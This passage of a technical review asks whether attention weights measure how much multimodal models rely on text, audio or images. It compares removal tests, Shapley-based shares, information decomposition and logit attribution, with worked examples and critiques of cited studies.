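In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining multimodal models one modality at a time. In one example, a model uses a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes to diagnose pneumonia. A heat map of the lungs and a set of highlighted words both look reasonable, but the model may have ignored the X-ray and relied on a phrase in the notes. Similarly, if a model rates a sarcastic remark as negative because of the speaker's tone, an explanation that highlights the cheerful words would miss the reason for the rating.

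Agarwal argues that attention shows where a model routes signals, not whether those signals were decisive. Agarwal also argues that attention maps do not measure how much each modality, such as audio or text, contributed overall. Even if one modality dominates, the maps may highlight parts of both.

This is a position paper, and its evidence on attention comes mostly from earlier work. It cites both 2019 papers as showing that attention can change without changing predictions. That is accurate, but it leaves out Wiegreffe and Pinter's evidence that learned weights mark informative words. The second point also needs a qualification. Anyone can add up attention by modality, but the total doesn't measure that modality's contribution.

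Agarwal also proposes a condition that explanations of multimodal models should meet. Replace modality m with a neutral input, such as a blank image, and measure the change in the model's output, Δf, and the change in the explanation for that modality, ΔE. Then there should be constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for every input,

ΔE ≥ α Δf − β

On this view, an explanation must change when the model loses something it relied on. An attention share can easily stay the same. For example, if a scorer gives every position the same weight, replacing the recording with silence of equal length leaves the audio share unchanged, even if the mark drops by a whole level.

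As written, though, the condition is too weak to catch this. Marks have a limited range, so a large enough β makes the right-hand side zero or negative for every answer, and then any explanation passes. The condition also sets only a lower limit on ΔE, so an explanation can change greatly even when the output doesn't. If a researcher deletes the audio frames instead of silencing them, the audio share always falls to zero, whether or not the mark changes. To be a useful test, the condition would need a fixed, small β, an upper limit on ΔE, and a rule for what counts as a neutral recording.

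## Measuring reliance on a modality directly

Researchers can test how much a model relies on a modality without looking at its attention weights. They change that modality, keep the rest of the input the same and record the effect, as Grover and colleagues did when they replaced candidates' voices with white noise. The result can depend both on how researchers remove the modality and on whether they record the output itself or its accuracy.

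### Training a model without the modality

The speech-scoring studies compare separate models trained on text, on audio and on both. This comparison shows how informative each input is, but not how the combined model uses it.

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, give a medical example where the two come apart. They predicted when head and neck cancer would return from a scan and a table of patient details. As well as training single-input models, they masked small parts of each input to the combined models and added up the changes in the output:

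share of m = total change from masking parts of m / total change from masking parts of every modality

The accuracy figures below are the proportion of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Image network | Scan only | Patient table only | Both | Scan's share of output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.709 | 0.572 | 0.705 | 65% |
| Vision transformer | 0.678 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0% |

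Adding the patient table didn't improve the first model, but masking it still caused 35% of the output change. The second model didn't use the scan, although the scan alone would have given better predictions. Anyone who compared only the single-input models would have concluded that the scan mattered most in both.

A single-input model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the modality. In *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022), an audio-only classifier of sentiment in video clips was right 71.04% of the time, the same score as a model that always answers "positive". That classifier learned nothing useful from the voices, but a better audio encoder might have.

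### Silence, noise or no audio

Researchers can test the combined model itself by replacing the recording. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) does this for questions about animal sounds, using random noise of the same length so that the duration still gives the same information. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at detecting whether a bird was present fell from 90.0% to 50.0%. If half the clips contained a bird, a model that always gave the same answer would also get 50%, so the noise removed all the benefit of listening.

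Replacing a recording with silence tests something slightly different from replacing it with an unrelated recording. *Mizar* (2026) describes a small audio-language model that lost 8.23 points on the MMAU benchmark when silence replaced the recording and 9.24 points when an unrelated recording replaced it. Both replacements remove evidence, but an unrelated recording can also supply evidence for a wrong answer.

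*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) omits the audio because silence may have effects of its own. It also tests the original language model from before audio training, which separates what the text alone reveals from how audio training changed the model's handling of text. But omitting the audio also changes the prompt. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* reports that telling text models the audio is missing substantially changes their answers.

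These controls also help interpret gains from training. According to *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026), the stronger methods for further training audio-language models still raised MMAU scores by about seven points when the only audio input was silence. Higher scores on audio questions therefore don't necessarily mean that a model uses audio better.

Replacing a recording with silence removes both the words and the voice, so it is a poor test of whether delivery matters. *GlobeAudio* (2026) replaces the recording with its transcript. This lowered Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by an average of 8.69 points, an estimate of how much the model gained from sound beyond the words. For a scorer that already has the transcript, the closest equivalent is to substitute a recording of a different voice reading the same words.

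### Swapping inputs between examples

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, avoid silence and noise by taking the modality from another example in the test set:

perceptual score of m = accuracy with the real inputs − average accuracy with m from other examples

They average over five random swaps. LXMERT, one of the models they tested, answers questions about images with 68.97% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 36.46% with the wrong images and 27.41% with the wrong questions, which gives scores of 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the question. A score can be negative if the modality was misleading the model.

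Gat and colleagues divide scores by the room for improvement over always giving the most common answer when they compare tasks, and by the model's accuracy when they compare models on one task. With the first method, a model that counts people in a crowd had an audio score of 9% with clear images and 24% with poor ones. The 24% is doubtful, because it was calculated from a difference in accuracy of 9.93 points, but the accuracies printed beside it differ by 5.93. Using 5.93 would give 14%, which is still higher than the score for clear images.

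The score also depends on which examples are swapped with each other. Hu and colleagues tested this with a sentiment model that combines text and audio at the input. Swapping the text reduced its accuracy by 21.8% on average. Accuracy barely changed when the new text came from a clip with the same label, but fell by 59.9% when the labels differed. In a speaking test where most candidates get the same mark, random swaps would often replace a recording with a similar one, making the audio look less important than it is.

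### Setting the fusion weight by hand

Some models have a single fusion weight that a researcher can adjust after training. In *Listening or Reading?*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2025) used one in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about sounds, with data from the 2025 DCASE challenge. They multiplied the audio vector by the weight λ and the text vector by 1 − λ, joined the two and passed them to a small classifier. They then varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 without retraining the network.

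The table shows accuracy in per cent. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large across the eleven settings if λ had no effect.

| Question type | Audio only | Text only | Best mix | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, such as time or place | 18.2 | 63.4 | 63.5 | < 0.001 |
| Acoustic features | 17.4 | 78.3 | 82.6 | < 0.001 |
| Facts about the species | 26.2 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 0.009 |
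| Counting sounds | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 0.96 |
| Timing of sounds | 27.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 0.99 |
| Comparing frequencies | 16.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 0.85 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the model depends more on text, but the audio-only column is weak evidence for this. The text contains the question and the answer options, so without it even a model that processed the audio perfectly would have to guess.

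The gains from adding audio are also uncertain. The best mix can't score below text alone, because text alone is one of the eleven settings. For acoustic features, the percentages are consistent with a set of just 23 questions, of which text alone gets 18 right and the best mix gets 19. The low p-value for this type therefore mostly reflects the sharp drop in accuracy when text is removed. Yin and colleagues see a clear dependence on audio for counting, but they acknowledge that the differences are small compared with the noise.

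### Dividing credit between overlapping inputs

Removing one modality at a time can miss much of what the modalities do together. Suppose a scorer gives these marks to one answer:

| Inputs available | Mark |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Text | 3.0 |
| Audio | 2.8 |
| Both | 3.2 |

Text and audio together raise the score by 1.2. Removing only text lowers it by 0.4, and removing only audio lowers it by 0.2. These two drops add up to only 0.6 because each modality can partly substitute for the other.

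The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs there are two orders:

text = ½ × [(3.0 − 2.0) + (3.2 − 2.8)] = 0.7

audio = ½ × [(2.8 − 2.0) + (3.2 − 3.0)] = 0.5

The two values add up to 1.2, the difference between the mark with both inputs and the mark with neither. An input that never changes the mark gets zero, and two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same value.

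Hu and colleagues also measure what they call cooperation between the inputs:

cooperation = both − text only − audio only + neither = 3.2 − 3.0 − 2.8 + 2.0 = −0.6

The negative result means that the two inputs contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions. Each Shapley value equals the effect of removing that input plus half of this 0.6. Splitting the overlap equally is a reasonable convention rather than a property of the model. If text and audio had been exact duplicates, removing either would have had no effect, but each would have had a Shapley value of 0.6.

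### Redundancy and synergy

Two inputs are redundant to the extent that they provide the same information about the answer. The overlap of 0.6 in the example could come from redundancy, since a recording and its transcript share the words. It could also come from a ceiling on the marks. The two inputs might then contain quite different evidence, but either one would bring the mark so close to the maximum that the other could add little.

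Partial information decomposition is a way to measure redundancy itself. As *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, Williams and Beer proposed it in 2010, and researchers now often use a definition from 2014 by Bertschinger and colleagues. It starts from mutual information, which is how much knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the answer, and divides it into four parts:

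total information = redundant + unique to text + unique to audio + synergistic

Synergistic information is available only when text and audio are combined. To find the information unique to text, the method considers every joint distribution that preserves the relationship between text and answer and the relationship between audio and answer. The unique part is the least information about the answer that text adds to audio in any of these distributions.

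Each input in the table is the result of a coin toss, and the tosses are independent except in the first row. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The values were calculated for this report from the 2014 definition.

| How the answer depends on the inputs | Redundant | Unique to text | Unique to audio | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
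| Text and audio are the same toss, and the answer copies it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer copies text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes" if text and audio differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Yes" only if both are heads | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing one input at a time underestimates the importance of redundant inputs and overestimates the importance of synergistic ones. Gat and colleagues tested a synthetic task in which the answer depended on whether two inputs had the same sign. Swapping either input lowered a neural network's accuracy from 100% to about 50%. The two drops add up to about 100 points, although the network was only 50 points better than guessing.

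*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) turns the decomposition into a percentage by dividing each modality's unique information by the total unique information. Amit and colleagues apply it to a model's internal vectors, which they first sort into clusters to make the calculation possible. But in three rows of the table, including the last, this percentage would be 0 divided by 0 even though the inputs fully determine the answer. The last row has no unique information under their own definition, although they describe it as having some. When text and audio overlap heavily, the percentage describes only the small part of the information that they don't share.

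In speech, audio and text often carry much of the same information. *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition* (2025) reports notable redundancy between them in two datasets of spoken opinions. Sound and pictures seem to overlap less. In models that take both, *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that most of the information is unique to one modality, with more coming from the pictures than the sound. It finds little synergy, even on questions designed to need both.

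### Removing interactions between modalities

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ask whether a model's accuracy depends on combining its inputs at all. Their method, EMAP, replaces the model's output with the closest sum of a text effect and an effect from the other modality. For the transcript tᵢ and recording aᵢ of answer i, the formula would be:

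EMAP output = average over all recordings of f(tᵢ, a) + average over all transcripts of f(t, aᵢ) − average over all pairs

Suppose a model gives a sincerity score of 1 when cheerful words come with a cheerful voice or gloomy words with a gloomy voice, and 0 when they don't match. With equal numbers of each, all three averages are 0.5, so the EMAP output is 0.5 for every clip. This output can't distinguish sincere clips from insincere ones, because the model's ability to do so came entirely from the interaction between words and voice.

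On a standard set of questions about images, EMAP lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. But on six of seven tasks using social media posts, it made almost no difference to the best models. In one of these, classifying the sentiment of tweets, a model that could combine words and pictures was 80.9% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a simple additive model. After EMAP it was still 80.7% accurate, so nearly all of its 4.8-point advantage came from using words and pictures better separately, rather than from interactions between them.

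A small loss under EMAP doesn't rule out synergy in the information-theoretic sense. In the last row of the coin-toss table, an additive score can reproduce every answer because each head adds to the score and only two heads pass the threshold. Hessel and Lee also point out that EMAP describes a particular model on a particular dataset, not what the task requires. EMAP doesn't measure which modality the model relies on more.

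### MM-SHAP and the case against attention

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, calculate a Shapley value for every token rather than for each modality as a whole. They developed the method for models that take text and images. It hides random combinations of words and image patches, records the model's output for each combination, and estimates each token's average effect φⱼ. The text share is then:

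T-SHAP = Σ (text tokens) |φⱼ| / Σ (all tokens) |φⱼ|

MM-SHAP uses the model's output rather than its accuracy, so it also works when the model is wrong. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that accuracy is especially misleading when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will usually still reject the caption when the picture is replaced with a different one, so its accuracy stays the same and the picture appears not to matter.

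They considered using attention weights for their score but rejected them, citing the 2019 dispute. They add that a token with a low weight can have a large effect, just as "a pinch of salt is enough to make food taste good". Attention also can't show that a token counted against the output. In a test on the model CLIP, an attention-based map gave similar values to the correct word in a caption and to a wrong word put in its place.

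Finally, Parcalabescu and Frank see no clear way to combine attention within and between modalities, across many heads and layers, into one share. Text-and-audio percentages have the same problem. The objection about negative effects is weaker here, since MM-SHAP itself drops the sign by summing absolute values.

The measures give different results for LXMERT on questions about images. Its accuracy was 31% with the image deleted and 8% with the question deleted. Text accounts for 61% of the combined accuracy loss from deleting each modality and 56% from swapping each (our calculations), but its share under MM-SHAP is 51.5%. Parcalabescu and Frank think the deletion result reflects the task more than the model. A model can guess a number if the question begins "how many", but it has little basis for a guess without the question.

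### Music questions

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) applied MM-SHAP to two audio-language models answering multiple-choice questions about music. They set short stretches of the recording to zero, replaced words with a mask token, and measured how the scores of the words in the model's original answer changed.

| Model | Audio share, with a worked example in the prompt | Accuracy | Audio share, no worked example | Accuracy |
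|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MU-LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The more accurate model used less audio. Two models are too few to show how accuracy and audio use are related in general, but they show that an even split between text and audio isn't a sign that a model uses the audio well. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, so MU-LLaMA was only slightly better than chance. Audio shares also did not differ clearly between right and wrong answers.

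The task had a much larger effect than the worked example. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the music instead, its audio share rose to 0.73 (printed as "0.73%"). One possible reason is that some of the text share on multiple-choice questions measures copying, because answers often repeat words from the options. If the model answers "a bell sound effect", hiding "bell" in the options makes that answer less likely, even if the model chose it by listening.

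In that example, the audio that most increased the score of the word "bell" included the moment when the bell rang, which is evidence that Qwen-Audio used the audio. The overall audio share was still low because individual stretches of sound had small effects compared with the words.

The audio share also depends on how the researcher masks the audio. Morais and Fuentes cut each recording into as many pieces as there were text tokens, so with 100 tokens, each piece of a ten-second recording would be a tenth of a second long. Removing the worked example from the prompt made the pieces longer, so the small changes in audio share could come from the prompt or from the masks. Morais and Fuentes suggest masking with noise or an average of neighbouring pieces instead of zeros, and consider the best choice an open problem.

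### Speech recognition with lip movements

Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, used the same kind of share to study six systems that recognise speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. They added background voices at different levels, the loudest with ten times the power of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels). In most systems, the audio share fell from 63–73% with clean sound to 38–46% with the loudest noise. Auto-AVSR's share stayed near 57% throughout, probably because it combines the two inputs with fixed weights.

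Removing the video when the sound was clean hardly changed the number of errors, yet the video's share by Shapley values was 27–37% in most systems. Redundancy can explain much of this gap, because lip movements carry some of the same information as the sound. Shapley values also count what the video could have supplied if parts of the sound had been missing.

Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret the audio share under heavy noise as a persistent bias towards audio. But the share uses absolute values, so audio that made the chosen words less likely would count as much as audio that made them more likely. We can tell from a share of 40% that the noisy audio still affected the output, but not whether it helped.

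### Weaknesses of direct measurements

All of these methods except retraining give the model a kind of input that may not have been in its training data. In the lip-reading experiment, four systems trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely without audio, while the two also trained on video alone did much better. A large drop in performance can therefore mean that the model depends on the modality, that it never learned to work without it, or both.

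The choice of replacement can even reverse the result. In one of the sentiment models that Hu and colleagues tested, replacing missing audio with zeros gave audio a Shapley score of −0.21% of the model's accuracy, so audio was slightly harmful by this measure. Replacing it with audio from other clips gave a score of 2.41%, so audio was slightly useful. When both modalities were missing, Hu and colleagues used the most common label, because the model's response to all zeros depended too much on how training had started.

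A scorer's output can change without its accuracy changing. If the human mark is 3.0 and the scorer's mark moves from 2.8 to 3.2 when the voice changes, the error is the same size but the candidate's result is different. A test provider who wants to know whether delivery affects marks therefore needs to measure the change in the mark. Accuracy is the better measure of whether the scorer uses delivery well.

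Absolute values can hide the direction of an effect, as they do in the lip-reading study. If one audio frame adds 0.3 to a score and another subtracts 0.3, the audio has no net effect, but MM-SHAP counts it as 0.6. If the words add 0.6 in total and none subtracts anything, MM-SHAP reports a 50-50 split. Morais and Fuentes found negative audio effects as strong as the positive ones in MU-LLaMA, so the model's balanced split may partly reflect audio effects that cancelled out.

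Taking absolute values also makes estimation errors harder to remove. Parcalabescu and Frank say that a small number of random combinations is enough for a whole dataset because fluctuations average out. That holds for signed effects, where errors in opposite directions cancel, but absolute values make both positive. A modality with many small effects can therefore get too large a share.

The size of the masked pieces also affects how important a modality appears. Gapp and colleagues warn that masking one pixel at a time would make an image look unimportant, because the model can fill in such small gaps. Masking very short slices of sound would likely have the same effect.

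The methods need very different amounts of computation. The table shows how many model runs each one needs to analyse 500 answers (own calculations), assuming 40 maskable tokens per answer for MM-SHAP and 2,000 combinations per answer for Dr. SHAP-AV.

| Method | Model runs for 500 answers |
|---|---|
| Silence in place of audio | 1,000 |
| Shapley values for two whole modalities | 2,000 |
| Perceptual score for one modality, five swaps | 3,000 |
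| MM-SHAP | 40,500 |
| EMAP | 250,000 |
| Dr. SHAP-AV | 1,000,000 |

Retraining needs no extra runs of the original model, but it requires training at least one new model. Exact Shapley values take little computation for a scorer with just a transcript and a recording, since they need only the four combinations in the worked example. Most of the computation comes from analysing parts of a modality, which is necessary for finding out which words or sounds mattered but not for dividing a mark between text and audio.

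## Attention shares compared with measured reliance

A researcher can measure attention and removal effects on the same model and inputs, then check whether one predicts the other. A few studies have done this, most of them in 2026. They work at different levels, comparing positions within one modality, averages over many examples, or modalities within a single prediction. A good result at one level doesn't imply a good result at the others.

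### Equal weights with unequal effects

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, built a small model that uses heart rhythm, brain activity, movement and speech to separate healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment. The speech input consists of four measurements: proportion of pauses, speaking rate, pitch variation and density of meaning.

An extra position with no input of its own attends to all four modalities. Each modality takes up one position, so sequence length can't distort the attention split, and equal weights would be 0.25 each. The model also has a parallel linear branch that uses all 22 measurements directly, so speech could change the score even if its attention weight were zero.

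The data are artificial, so the researchers knew how much signal each modality contained. They measured reliance by replacing one modality's measurements with their training averages and recording the fall in AUC. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen impaired person above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows four of the nine settings. In the last one, the diagnosis depends on whether a heart signal and a brain signal have the same sign, so neither signal is informative alone.

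| Setting | Mean attention weights | Fall in AUC without heart | Without brain | Without movement | Without speech | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One underlying cause | 0.250 each | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.00 |
| Speech contains only noise | 0.250 each | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.027 | −0.002 | +0.17 |
| Different noise levels | 0.250 each | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.015 | +0.15 |
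| Heart–brain interaction, 1,440 people | From 0.245 to 0.255 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.028 | +0.70 |

In the seven settings without this interaction, every mean weight was between 0.249 and 0.251, while the removal effects ranged from −0.002 to +0.041. The rank correlation between weights and removal effects averaged +0.07. Speech received a quarter of the attention even when it was pure noise.

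The correlation is weak evidence, because weights that differ only in the third decimal place have an almost arbitrary order. The more useful finding is that a model can give text and audio equal weights and still rely on one much more than the other. These seven settings don't show whether clearly unequal weights would track reliance any better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to hope for more. If several instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors, the best average weights each one by the inverse of its error variance:

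ideal weight of m = (1/σₘ²) / Σₖ (1/σₖ²)

Attention could in principle learn something similar. In the setting with different noise levels, the standard deviations were 0.8 for heart, 1.2 for brain, 1.8 for movement and 0.6 for speech. Based on these alone, the ideal weights would be 29%, 13%, 6% and 52% (own calculation), but the model gave each modality 25%. In a separate test with simulated sensor faults, the faulty modality's weight did not consistently fall either.

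The parallel branch is part of the explanation. In the seven settings without the interaction, the attention weights described only a minor part of the computation, since the attention branch accounted for 11–29% of the variation in the score and the linear branch alone separated the groups about as well as the whole model.

In the interaction setting with 1,440 people, the attention branch accounted for 46% of the variation, and the average rank correlation rose to +0.70. This is unlikely to be chance, because unrelated rankings of four modalities would usually give an average correlation within about 0.2 of zero across eight simulated datasets (own calculation). But the weights still didn't reflect the size of the differences in reliance. Removing the heart data hurt performance about 2.5 times as much as removing speech, yet its attention weight was only 4% larger (0.255 compared with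 0.246).

The researchers also tried training settings that made the weights vary more from person to person, but AUC stayed the same or fell. Removal was also an imperfect measure. Its rank correlation with the true strength of the signal averaged +0.37 and was slightly negative in one setting.

### Removing the image where attention favoured text

Wu and colleagues sorted questions about images into five equal groups by dominance index, the ratio of attention per text token to attention per image token. They then measured how accurately LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with and without the image.

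| Group | Dominance index | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest preference for text | 0.7–1.8 | 15% | 20% |
| Strongest preference for text | 6.0–15.6 | 30% | 10% |

Removing the image lowered accuracy by 20 points in the group with the strongest preference for text and raised it by 5 points in the group with the weakest. If the index measured reliance on text, removing the image should have mattered least in the first group. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model attends too little to images exactly when it needs them.

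The groups may be too small to support that. The accuracies are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 questions per group. In that case, the 20-point loss is a net change of four questions and the 5-point gain is a net change of one. Even if only four answers had changed, all for the worse, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in eight (own calculation). Larger groups would make the evidence stronger, but then the accuracies would all be multiples of five only through coincidence or rounding.

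The length of the question could also produce the pattern. LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens. If text and image each received half the attention, the index would be 9.6 for a question with 60 text tokens and 1.4 for one with 400 (own calculation). The first question would fall in the top group and the second in the bottom one, even though the model divided its attention the same way. Longer questions may also contain more of what the model needs, making the image less necessary. The result is therefore a reason not to use this index to find questions where the image doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that the model allocates attention badly.

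### Dividing the score of a single word

Both of those comparisons measure performance over many examples, which says little about individual outputs. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* describes a method called MALT, which divides the score of each generated word between the modalities. The score is the logit, the number a model gives each candidate token before turning the numbers into probabilities:

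logit = video + audio + prompt + words generated so far + remainder

The remainder includes constants in the network and anything read from tokens before the first audio or video token.

For a linear scorer, a position's contribution is its attention weight times the effect of its vector on the mark. MALT extends this to a deep network. In each layer and head, the contribution of position p is

αₚ × (R · vₚ)

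where vₚ is the value vector and R gives the effect of a vector at that point on the final logit. To find R, the method works backwards from the last layer. It keeps the attention weights, the scaling factors and the gates in the feed-forward networks at the values they had for that input. Adding the results over heads and layers gives each position's total.

Over 74,771 tokens, the parts added up to the logit with an average error of 0.11%. This confirms the arithmetic but not the interpretation, since many other ways of dividing the logit would also add up. MALT splits interactions inside the feed-forward networks equally, and other splits changed some shares a lot. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the share from words already generated ranged from −9% to 24% for words that describe sounds, depending on the split. Video contributed more than audio in every model under every split the researchers used.

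Nine models wrote one-sentence captions for 300 videos, and MALT measured how much audio and video contributed to words for sounds, such as "crying", and words for their sources, such as "baby". In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, audio supplied 9% of the logit for sound words and 5% for source words, while video supplied 26% and 41%, respectively. In all nine models, audio contributed relatively more to sound words and video relatively more to source words.

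Mismatched clips, which paired the sound of one event with video of another, provided a better check. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B named the event in the audio, audio contributed an average of 5.90 to the logit and video contributed 0.00. When it named the event in the video, audio contributed 0.19 and video 8.32. In all six models that produced enough words for the event in the audio, audio contributed more than video to those words. These results are for single words, the level at which a test provider would need to explain one candidate's mark.

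### When one modality makes up for another

The researchers then replaced the sound with silence or the pictures with black frames, kept the caption fixed, and recalculated the contributions. The table shows the average changes in three cases. It leaves out the prompt and the remainder, so the rows don't add up to the change in the logit.

| Model and words | Replacement | Video | Audio | Words generated so far | Logit |
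|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV, sounds | Silence | +0.46 | −1.99 | +0.54 | −2.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, sources | Silence | +0.69 | −0.66 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, sources | Black frames | −7.02 | +3.17 | +1.36 | −3.30 |

In the first row, the logit fell by about as much as the contribution from audio. In the second row, video made up for the lost audio almost exactly. A removal test alone would suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni 3B did not use audio for these words, although audio had been contributing to them. With black frames, audio and the earlier words made up for more than half of the loss from video.

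The increase from earlier words occurred in all nine models with both replacements. The researchers reused the caption the model had written with the full input, so an earlier word like "siren" could still support a later word after the sound was removed. A scorer that outputs one number has no earlier words to rely on, but its transcript and recording can substitute for each other in the same way.

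Averaging over both orders of removal, as a Shapley value does, reduces this problem. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio contribution had the same sign as the removal effect for 48% of words when only the sound was removed, and for 95% with Shapley values.

In MiniCPM-o 4.5, by contrast, replacing the sound with silence reduced the audio contribution to sound words by 2.01 but raised their logit by 2.98. With both sound and pictures removed, the median logit over all the matched words rose from 106.75 to 129.38. Silence is therefore not a neutral replacement for this model. The higher logits don't necessarily make the words more likely, because the logits of other words may have risen as well.

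Replacing the audio with quiet white noise instead of silence didn't solve the problem. Like silence, the noise raised the logit for sound words, by 3.54, but it lowered the logit for source words by 2.15, whereas silence had raised it by 1.20. A researcher who tested only source words could therefore report opposite effects of removing the audio, depending on the replacement.

### Attention totals against changes in the logit

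The supplement to the MALT paper contains the most direct test of attention totals. For three models, the researchers added up the attention from the position that predicts a word to all audio positions, and separately to all video positions. They then checked whether words predicted with more attention to audio lost more of their logit when silence replaced the sound.

They compared these totals with MALT, with gradient × input, and with two earlier methods, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit, which also trace an output back through the network. The table shows each method's correlation with the effect of silence across more than 500 words per model.

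| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| MALT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| AttnLRP | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

In the first two models, attention was informative about measured reliance, but much less so than the methods that trace the logit. Including the length of the value vectors helped, and including their direction helped more, as expected if a position's effect depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. The choice of layers also mattered a great deal. Last-layer attention was the better of the two plain attention totals for VideoLLaMA2.1 but useless for Qwen2.5-Omni.

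Gradient × input did worse than attention over all layers in both of those models. Bastings and Filippova recommended saliency methods like this one over attention, but replacing attention with a saliency method does not always improve on it.

No method worked well for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Silence and noise both had strange effects on that model, so the removal test may be as much at fault as the methods.

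A correlation across words doesn't show whether the split within each word is right. The researchers therefore also checked whether the modality with the higher score was the one whose removal lowered the logit more. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, removing video lowered the logit more for 464 of 543 words, so always answering "video" would be right 85% of the time. The attention methods were right about as often (85–86%) because they gave video the higher score for 97–100% of words. They identified at most 11% of the words for which audio mattered more.

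MALT identified 54% of those words, and 97% of the words for which video mattered more. With the two groups weighted equally, MALT scored 76% and the attention methods 50–55%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. For VideoLLaMA2.1, MALT scored 74% and the attention methods 50–52%.

So attention totals can contain some information about which words depend more on the sound, even if they almost never indicate that audio is the more important modality. One reason is that the model computes its attention before it chooses a word, so the totals at that position are the same for every candidate. The contributions to the logits for "man" and "baby", however, can be quite different.

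### Class averages in a sound classifier

Some evidence is more favourable to attention. Fayek and Kumar (2020), in *Large Scale Audiovisual Learning of Sounds with Weakly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier to recognise 527 kinds of sound in video clips. They first trained one model on the sound and another on the pictures. A small network then looked at both models' outputs and chose a weight between 0 and 1 for audio, separately for each clip and each class, with the rest going to the pictures:

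combined output = α × audio output + (1 − α) × visual output

They averaged α over all the test clips containing a given sound and treated the average as an estimate of how important audio was for that class. Audio received almost all the weight in more than 110 classes, and the pictures received almost all of it in about 38. The pictures received over 90% of the weight in more than 70 classes, including those 38.

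This fits how the separate models performed. The audio model did better on most classes, such as whispering and heartbeats, but the visual model did better on 117, including buses and shuffling cards. Overall, the audio model had a mean average precision of 38.35 out of 100, compared with 25.73 for the visual model and 46.16 for the combination.

The design also avoids several usual problems. Each modality has one weight, so length has no effect and there are no attention sinks. The two models remain separate until the weighting step, so audio information can't reach the visual output. In the best version, the numbers that α multiplies all lie between 0 and 1, so very large values can't offset a modality's small weight.

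But the match is between two overall distributions. Fayek and Kumar don't report whether the 117 classes that the visual model recognised better are the ones where the pictures received more weight. A class-by-class correlation would be a much stronger test. A final network also processes the weighted outputs and can mix information between classes, so the weight labelled "bus" may affect other classes too. When Fayek and Kumar removed that network, precision fell to 40.84.

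The comparison is also with separately trained models, so it measures how informative each modality is, not how much the combined classifier relied on it. Class averages also give little information about a single clip. If audio gets a weight of 0.9 in half of the clips with a siren and 0.1 in the other half, the average is 0.5, but no clip has a weight near that.

### Spread-out attention and correct answers

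*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) examines individual answers. Its benchmark has more than 3,000 questions that either require a model to combine information from several modalities or present it with a contradiction, such as a video that shows what caused an event while the soundtrack indicates a different cause.

They measured how evenly attention was spread over text, audio and images with the Shannon entropy, averaged over the middle layers:

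H = −Σₘ pₘ log₂ pₘ

pₘ is the share of modality m. With three modalities, H is 1.58 when the shares are equal and 0 when one modality has the entire share. A split of 95% for text and 2.5% for each of the other two gives 0.34, while a split of 70%, 15% and 15% gives 1.18 (own calculation).

In five of the six combinations of three models and two question types, entropy was significantly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A model that attends almost entirely to text is therefore more likely to be wrong on these questions, as one would expect if attention to audio and images helps the model use them.

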